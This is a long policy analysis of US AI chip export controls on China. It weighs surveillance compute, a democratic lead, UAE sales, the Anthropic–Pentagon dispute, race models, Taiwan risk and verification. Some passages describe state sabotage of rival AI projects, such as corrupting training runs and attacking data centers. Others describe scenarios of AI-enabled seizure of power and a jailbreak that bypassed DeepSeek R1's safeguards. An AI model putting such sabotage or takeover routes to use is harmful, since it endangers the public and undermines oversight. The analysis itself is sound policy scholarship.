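Supporters can reply that chips used for surveillance are unavailable for other work. If China had one million chips and used half of them to analyze surveillance video, its AI companies and the rest of its economy would have to share the other half. By the formula for turning a compute deficit into a delay, halving a developer's compute puts its models about eight months further behind if efficiency improves threefold a year. If China had four million chips, using 500,000 for video would delay its developers by only about six weeks. Mass surveillance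 therefore delays AI progress more when chips are scarce, and a government that wants to lead the world in AI may decide to do less surveillance.

The delay to new models also matters to the security services. Besides the drone systems that Anthropic mentions, McFaul and Bresnick found a military request for a training range for AI-assisted hacking that would use DeepSeek's models. Private companies, not the government, develop China's best models, so if a shortage slows those companies, the army and police get better models later, even if they have all the chips they asked for.

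This reply is weak for uses that need only existing models, such as reading messages or recognizing faces. It is stronger for replacing human enforcers, which no current model can do. Even there, the number of chips may not be the main obstacle. China has roughly two million police officers. If a future model could do an officer's desk work, and one chip could run 100 copies of it, two million copies would take 20,000 chips. If each copy needed ten times as much compute, they would take 200,000, still a fifth of the reduced supply in the example. The controls would then protect people mainly by delaying the model's development, because once it existed the government would probably have enough chips to run it.

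## Whether a democratic lead would reduce misuse

If chip controls protect people mainly by delaying China's best models, the value of the controls depends on what other countries do during the delay. The fifth premise is that the leading countries use the delay to reduce misuse, and do not cancel the gain through misuse of their own.

### What a lead could achieve

Anthropic's *2028* paper describes five ways a lead of 12 to 24 months could reduce misuse. The table shows what each would require and how much of its effect would remain after China caught up.

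| Use of the lead | What has to happen in 12 to 24 months | What remains afterwards | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense against cyber and military attack | Companies and governments find and repair the weaknesses that the new AI could exploit | The repairs, but no protection against flaws that only later models can find | Countries that China might attack |
| Deterrence | Armed forces put the new AI into service, and Beijing learns enough about it to be cautious | Very little, unless the lead continues | Countries that China might attack |
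| Bargaining | Both governments sign an agreement and find a way to check that the other complies | The agreement, if Beijing still thinks it worth keeping | Depends on the terms |
| Setting rules | Allied countries agree on standards, and companies build to them | Standards that many countries already use | People in the countries that adopt them |
| Supplying the world's AI | American companies build data centers and win customers abroad | Customers who would find it expensive to switch | People whose governments would otherwise buy Chinese surveillance tools |

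The evidence is strongest for cyber defense, because Firefox's developers have already used early access to Mythos Preview to repair their browser. The value of a longer lead depends on how fast engineers can make such repairs. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's hospitals and power grids, and engineers repair a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. After four months, about the shortest lag in recent measurements, 656 flaws remain. After 12 months 282 remain, and after 24 months 80 remain. But if engineers repair just 2% a month, as they might with old equipment that is hard to take offline, 616 flaws remain after 24 months.

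Deterrence would work only if the United States kept renewing its lead. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability within weeks of getting the model. If so, China could do the same once it caught up, and the deterrent would last only as long as the lead. If Ding is right that armies take decades to absorb a new technology, the United States could not build much of a deterrent in two years.

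Bargaining is difficult for a similar reason. If Beijing expects to catch up in 18 months, it can refuse to negotiate, or sign an agreement and break it later. It would be more likely to comply if the United States supplied something valuable and could cut it off, such as chips. But selling chips would shrink the lead that gave Washington its bargaining power. Access to American models over the internet, which Amodei has suggested for work such as drug development, would be a better offer because the hardware would stay outside China. American companies would still have to stop Chinese customers from distilling the models.

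Rules and sales would influence countries that want American AI, but not a government that builds its own. In Anthropic's better scenario, Chinese companies lose most of the world market but keep "a narrow group of autocracies," the customers most likely to use AI for repression. American sales would reduce the use of exported AI for repression mainly among governments between those autocracies and the democracies, which might have bought Chinese surveillance tools because they were cheap. Even there, this would work only if American suppliers refused to sell the same tools.

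### The rival's own citizens

Amodei accepts that Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party. Critics reply that this weakens the case for an American lead, because authoritarian rule describes how a government treats its own people, while other countries have reason to fear a government that is aggressive abroad. Dictatorships and democracies alike may start wars or leave their neighbors alone. Supporters who want to prevent Chinese aggression need evidence about China's conduct toward other countries, and those who want to protect Chinese citizens need to explain how a foreign lead would do so.

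Anthropic's best argument is that the country with the strongest AI will shape the rules and norms for everyone. It argues that if repressive governments lead, the results are likely to be worse for their own citizens and for foreigners. It also expects the leading American systems to make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights, but it doesn't explain how. Even if an American model refuses to help a censor, Chinese police can use a Chinese model that does not refuse.

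Of the five uses in the table, bargaining could do the most for people in China, because only an agreement could commit Beijing to treating them differently. Anthropic gives AI governance, strategic competition and trade as examples of what Washington might bargain over. A government with limited leverage would probably use it for its own security first. The United States could also use its lead to develop tools that help people evade censorship and surveillance, but the tools would have to get past China's internet controls to reach users.

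The delay would also prolong the period in which soldiers and police could protect Chinese citizens by refusing orders, but that protection would end once China caught up. A lead therefore does much more for China's neighbors than for its citizens.

### Adversaries and autocracies

The controls do not divide the world into democracies and autocracies. Besides China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the strictest rules cover 18 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most of these countries are authoritarian, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Iraq and Lebanon, which hold competitive elections. Hostility to the United States is not the same as dictatorship, since many dictatorships are friendly to it.

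The government of the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy friendly to the United States, faces fewer restrictions on advanced AI chips than the governments of Brazil and Indonesia, which are democracies. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on July 10, lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, obtain these chips without a license. The same applies to two Emirati AI companies, which must become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. Subject to conditions, the agencies can also import some goods that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons without individual licenses.

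The November 2026 rule kept these privileges, along with the presumption of approval for Emirati buyers who still need a license. It treated some democracies less favorably. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule, because Israel is outside the favored groups of countries. The Emirates had joined one of those groups in July.

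A 2025 agreement reportedly lets the Emirates import 500,000 advanced AI chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi (Middle East AI News, *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*). At the rates used earlier for China, reading all the messages of the Emirates' roughly 11 million people would take about 25 chips. Having a general model watch every camera would take about 39,000, if the Emirates had as many cameras per person as the estimate for China assumed. G42's quota for a single year would cover both more than twice over. A shortage of compute would therefore not stop the government from monitoring its people this way, though the agreement does not show that it plans to, and American cloud companies will use many of the chips to serve customers across the region.

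The case for these sales is that the buyers are aligned with the United States and that selling to them gives Washington influence. In the July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Supporters can add that a government that relies on American chips and cloud companies has to consider American wishes, because Washington could cut off further supplies. They also warn that buyers refused by the United States may turn to China. That warning is weak for now, because Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips even for Chinese customers.

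Opponents worry about diversion and repression. The Bureau has better safeguards against diversion than against repression. It stations an export control officer in the Emirates and works with the local authorities to monitor trade. The November rule on remote access still applies there, as Legal 500 notes, so an Emirati data center cannot use its special status to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But license-free sales remove a check that officials would otherwise make before each shipment.

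There is much less protection against repression. The safeguards the Bureau describes in the July rule concern diversion, record-keeping and buyers' ability to comply with export law, not how Emirati agencies treat people. Washington could use its influence to demand limits on surveillance, but a government that values the Emirates as a military partner and investor has reasons not to.

China has more than a hundred times as many people as the Emirates, so Emirati repression alone is unlikely to cancel the benefit of delaying China's. The balance could change if Washington offered the same terms to larger autocracies, or if Emirati companies sold surveillance services abroad. Supporters of the controls would then have to weigh the repression the sales made possible against whatever the controls prevented in China.

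### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

Export controls do not limit the US government's own compute. Reading every message sent by 340 million Americans would take about 800 chips at the earlier rates, and American companies have millions of them. Any protection against misuse by the US government must come from laws, courts, and voters, and from companies that refuse to help.

In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its restrictions on the US military's use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from a court petition. The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September it demanded the right to "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped all its other restrictions.

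Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. According to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*, it also argued that AI could assemble scattered records into a detailed profile of anyone's life, and that such surveillance is lawful only because the law has not kept up. Amodei said that military operations were for the military to decide, and that the company wanted only these two broad exceptions.

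TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon replied that private AI companies should not dictate how the military conducts operations. Officials also argued that the restrictions created uncertainty and could lead to military technology being shut off mid-operation, according to ČT24's *Firma Anthropic uspěla u soudu ve sporu s Pentagonem*. The surveillance limit also affected the FBI, the Secret Service and immigration agencies.

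On March 4, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Anthropic that he was designating it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations barred defense contractors from using the company's technology in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged them in different courts and got opposite results.

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one of the designations, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude." The military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August, Lin struck down the designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

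In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

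The Pentagon asked for the freedom to do whatever the law allows, but the dispute does not show that it was conducting mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic believes the law allows too much, and its only protection against the uses it objects to was a contract term that the government punished it for keeping. Even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon can buy from a company that sets no such limits. The surveillance limit also protected only Americans, so it would not have prevented mass surveillance of foreigners.

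Supporters of a democratic lead can point out that Anthropic refused in public, sued the government and won one of its cases. A Chinese company that refused its army's demands would have no independent court to turn to. This difference is important, but it also means that the safety of a democratic lead depends on the courts and other institutions that limit the government.

### Seizing power within the leading country

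Those institutions could fail altogether if a small group used the strongest AI to take control. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes several ways this might happen. A company that wins the AI race could gradually merge with the most ambitious parts of its government, and the leaders of both could share the gains. The government could also seize the company, or the company could overthrow the government.

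A democratic leader who wanted to ignore an election result would today need thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate. AI systems that could do their work and obeyed the leader would remove this obstacle, as they would for a dictator. Courts and legislatures also rely on people to carry out their decisions, so a ruling against the leader might have no effect if these machines replaced the people who enforce it.

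The danger of a new dictatorship depends on how far the leading developer's AI is ahead of everyone else's in the same country. A two-year American lead over China need not create a large gap within America, since several American companies could share the lead. But some ways of protecting the lead would widen the domestic gap. When a company withholds its best model to prevent Chinese developers from distilling it, American legislators, judges and journalists may not be able to use it either. A large national lead would also leave no foreign country with AI strong enough to resist a new American dictatorship.

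Whether restricting China's access to advanced computing reduces misuse depends partly on how likely the United States would be to abuse a larger lead. Suppose that without the controls, each country has a 50% chance of becoming the dominant AI power, and that the controls raise the American chance to 80%. Suppose also that a dominant China would have a 60% chance of imposing lasting authoritarian rule at home or abroad, and a dominant United States a 10% chance. The controls would then reduce the overall risk from 35% to 20%. But if a larger lead made abuse easier and raised the American figure from 10% to 30%, the overall risk with the controls would be 36%, slightly higher than without them.

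In this example, the controls reduce the risk as long as the American figure stays below about 29%. Someone can therefore distrust American leaders and still favor an American lead, unless they expect the lead to destroy most of the checks on those leaders. This is a reason to build the checks before the lead grows, for instance by giving Congress and the courts access to AI as strong as the president's.

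### Control of compute as a source of power

Chip rules could also concentrate power directly. Critics of strict limits on compute argue that whoever enforced such limits worldwide would control one of the most important resources in the economy, and could use that control to stay in power. They consider this especially dangerous while democratic institutions are weakening.

Supporters of strict limits sometimes compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have monitored for decades. Critics reply that uranium has only two main uses in large quantities, bombs and electricity, and that inspectors can check how a power plant uses its uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many uses, and nobody has found a technical way to block only the dangerous ones while respecting the privacy of other users. Some of these critics still accept export controls and rules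 that require sellers to know their customers, because these are much less intrusive.

Astral Codex Ten replies that chip rules need not involve watching citizens. The essay defends Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement to regulate AI jointly. The plan would require chip factories, large buyers and data centers to register with their government and accept inspections. The essay compares this to US regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burdens manufacturers, pharmacies, doctors and patients but has not created a surveillance state. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops and phones do not contain one. Training a single leading model on consumer devices would take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

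The essay acknowledges that Plan A has drawbacks. The plan would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030 and might require a tax on consumer devices if production grew fast enough. But neither measure would require officials to search anyone's computer.

This answers the fear of surveillance well, but the fear of concentrated power less well. Under Plan A, software would eventually let either the American or the Chinese government halt the chips in any data center at any time. To offset this power, the plan would spread AI more widely. Companies would have to publish their training methods, and the planners expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Astral Codex Ten is less confident and warns that a government could adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it.

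Today's export controls are much narrower than Plan A. American companies can buy chips for use at home without an export license, and neither government can switch off the other's data centers. But the controls already let US officials decide which foreign companies may build advanced AI. In the July rule for the Emirates, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved companies by name, pressed two of them to become American and promised to look favorably on applications involving a third, MGX. Officials who can grant such favors can ask for something in return, even if it has nothing to do with preventing misuse. The law also let the Bureau put the rule into effect without first inviting public comment, so the executive branch can change who gets the chips with little warning.

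## Side effects: racing, conflict and lost cooperation

Even if American institutions prevent abuse at home, restricting China's access to advanced computing could lead both countries to develop AI less carefully, make war more likely, or destroy the trust that safety agreements need. Most of the evidence is theoretical, drawn from mathematical models, war games and comparisons with nuclear weapons. War is the most serious of these dangers because even a small increase in its likelihood could outweigh the benefit of preventing a good deal of repression.

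### Speed against safety

Anthropic claims that close competition makes AI less safe. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release products without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe.

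Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would be safer. In ChinAI, he quotes *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an influential model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

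Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. Every team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others do.

The result depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other. The values in the table come from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity set to 1.

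| What each team knows | µ | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 2 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 10 | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. More knowledge generally adds to the danger too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

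Ding quotes the exception, which concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead. The exception also assumes that teams know nothing about their rivals, but American and Chinese developers can compare their models on public benchmarks. The case where everyone's capability is known fits them better, and there a larger lead makes the leader safer.

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then at most about s − Δ. Its expected payoff from staying behind is s(1 − e), so it will stay behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 20% and a lead of 0.6 allows 60%.

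This supports Anthropic, but the same formula shows how the controls could backfire. If they increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 60% to 50%. The lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, so if an American company's nearest rival is also American, holding China back does not give the company time for safety work. The two companies would need an agreement or a law that slowed them both.

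Anthropic's evidence from outside the model is mostly about Chinese developers. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of last year. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that slowing Chinese developers could directly reduce accidents and misuse, but they do not show that close competition caused the carelessness.

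America's existing lead has not made the US government cautious. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of falling behind competitors. Anthropic could answer that a lead of a few months is too short for anyone to relax. That may be right, but no government has had a two-year lead, so nobody knows whether one would use the time for safety.

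Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear sign in China's words or actions that it wants to build superintelligence first. Tighter chip controls are meant to help win such a race, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, the controls could help start one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that foreign governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace with the United States. A country short of chips cannot develop AI as fast, but it can skip safety tests to save time and compute.

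### Whether the controls endanger Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war would probably stop production, because the factories depend on foreign machines and materials. If Chinese companies relied on these chips, their government would have a reason to keep the peace. Some argue that US export restrictions have therefore left China with less to lose by attacking.

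By the earlier estimates, China gains the use of Nvidia chips equal to about 1.7% of the company's output in 2026, compared with the 20–25% it might have received without the controls. If chip production in Taiwan halted, China would therefore lose less than a tenth of the new computing power it might have lost without the controls. The United States and its allies would lose most of their new supply, though they would keep a much larger stock of existing chips.

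However, a war over Taiwan would threaten China's foreign trade and armed forces as well as its supply of AI chips, and could lead to a nuclear exchange with the United States. Chinese manufacturers would also lose the ordinary chips they can still buy from Taiwan, since the controls cover only advanced ones. Lifting the controls might not make China dependent on Taiwan's AI chips again, because Beijing blocked most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved.

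There is little direct evidence on whether chip controls make war over Taiwan more or less likely. China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since the controls began, but the chips have become more valuable since then, and a government can wait for a better moment. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, but they base this judgment on existing tensions over the island, not on a measured effect of chip controls.

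### Sabotage and preventive attack

A government that expects to fall permanently behind may decide to act while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this already limits what any country can do with AI. China would be at the mercy of the United States if the United States built superintelligence and controlled it, and would also be in danger if the United States lost control of it. China would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction."

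"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating steps a government could take against a rival's AI projects. The government would start with spying, then secretly corrupt the rival's training runs, then openly attack the power or cooling of its data centers with cyberweapons. After that would come missile strikes on data centers and, last, threats against targets unrelated to AI. There are partial precedents involving nuclear programs. The Stuxnet malware secretly sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment program. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but did not, and China got the bomb.

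Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, China has such a disadvantage, and it is growing. But Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a free market in which any adversary who can pay could buy chips, and they want strict tracking to keep AI chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

People who want the United States to win the race to superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if so, rivals have good reason to attack the project. A race avoids a serious risk of war only if the rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot tell how close the leader is, or think they can still win. American officials and companies have explained the stakes in public, and a project that needs millions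 of chips is hard to hide. Strict chip controls make the third condition less likely to hold, since supporters want them to ensure that China cannot win.

Katzke and Futerman point to a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players do not face the consequences of a real war and the game's designers decide how powerful the AI is.

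There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and bombing the data centers of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Some scholars, such as the political scientist James Fearon, doubt that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If they are right, China could fall far behind without being defenseless. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

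Protecting an American lead could also make the standoff less stable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires that each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. American companies have good reason to tighten security, because it stops China from stealing their models. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile attack.

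*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could lower the danger of conflict by convincing rivals that it would not use powerful AI to dominate them. Complete trust might not be necessary, since a rival that was somewhat more confident of US restraint might decide that war was not worth the risk. Chip controls make it harder to convince rivals of that restraint, especially when supporters of the controls talk of military superiority.

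The increase in war risk that would cancel the controls' benefit depends on what they prevent. In the earlier example with two possible dominant powers, the controls cut the risk of lasting authoritarian rule from 35% to 20%. Someone who thought a nuclear war equally bad could accept an increase of up to 15 percentage points in the risk of one. But the benefit is that large only if AI can make a country dominant, and in that case China also has the most reason to attack. If the controls only delay some repression by a year or two, even a one-point increase in the chance of nuclear war would be a very large risk to accept for that benefit.

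### Leverage and trust

Anthropic says talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls undermine the cooperation Anthropic says it wants, though he accepts that the controls might be worth it.

Katzke and Futerman offer a way to compare these views. They describe the choice between racing and holding back as a "trust dilemma," in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. The United States does better on average by holding back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

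That threshold is low because the example makes winning a race alone almost worthless. Supporters of chip controls would choose different numbers. If racing alone were worth 9 and being left behind meant a loss of 20, the United States would have to be more than 95% sure that China would cooperate before doing so itself. Chip controls could help by creating a shortage of compute that kept China from getting far by cheating. The American loss might then be only 5, and being about 86% sure would be enough.

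The shortage has the opposite effect on China. With few chips, it could not catch up if the United States broke the agreement, so it would need to trust Washington more than before. Both governments must feel safe enough to sign, and while leverage can get Beijing to negotiate, it does not by itself convince Beijing that the United States will keep its promises.

Inspection could replace some of this trust. Chips could be built to report their location or the kind of work they are doing, so that inspectors could check that neither country was secretly training a banned model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose adding location reporting through the chips' built-in software. Ding worries that chip controls would undermine this method in particular. A country that has switched to its own chips will not have American reporting features in them, and one that has lost access to American chips has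 reason to suspect that such features could also spy on it or shut down its computers.

Inspectors could also visit data centers, possibly with an AI system that examines the code and reports only whether it follows the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues call this speculative. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Their expectation is doubtful at present because the same companies use the same kinds of chips to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers.

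### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and Chinese governments have kept talking despite the controls. Their leaders met three times between May and November 2026. In September they agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

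The remote access rule came out on November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened to retaliate if Washington went ahead, according to The Business Times' *Trump lands in China for historic three-way meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). China could do so by resuming its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It had suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

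The November 19 meeting was still friendly. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

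Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

The controls have not prevented talks, and Xi offered cooperation despite a new restriction that week. The talks have produced a channel, a dialogue and a statement of principle, but no limits that either side can check. China's reasons for joining them are also unclear. Xi wanted to slow the growth of export restrictions, which suggests that the controls gave Washington some leverage. But he also had reasons unrelated to chips to want stable relations, including a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027.

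The statement on military decisions could reduce one danger from autonomous weapons, but none of the announced commitments covers either government's use of AI to surveil or repress its own people.

### Other policies against the same misuse

Washington could restrict surveillance uses instead of the general supply of chips. These limits would cover cameras, software and services for police agencies that commit abuses, as the 2019 blacklist did in part. They would target repression more directly than chip denial does and give Beijing less reason to fear permanent inferiority, but the agencies need so few chips for most surveillance that they can often find another supplier.

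Conditional sales would let Chinese companies buy chips if they accepted terms such as location reporting and independent checks on the chips' use. This would preserve more trade than denying chips, and Washington could stop sales to buyers who broke the rules. But it would also add to China's total compute, and the Chinese army has already obtained chips through companies and universities.

Mutually verified limits would require the United States and China to restrict the most dangerous AI development and accept inspections. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armies want the abilities a moratorium would ban, and that without verification each side would keep working in secret. Unlike chip denial, verified limits would also restrain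 the United States and give China less reason to attack, but they need China's consent. A ban on superintelligence would also leave the Chinese government free to use the AI it already has for repression.
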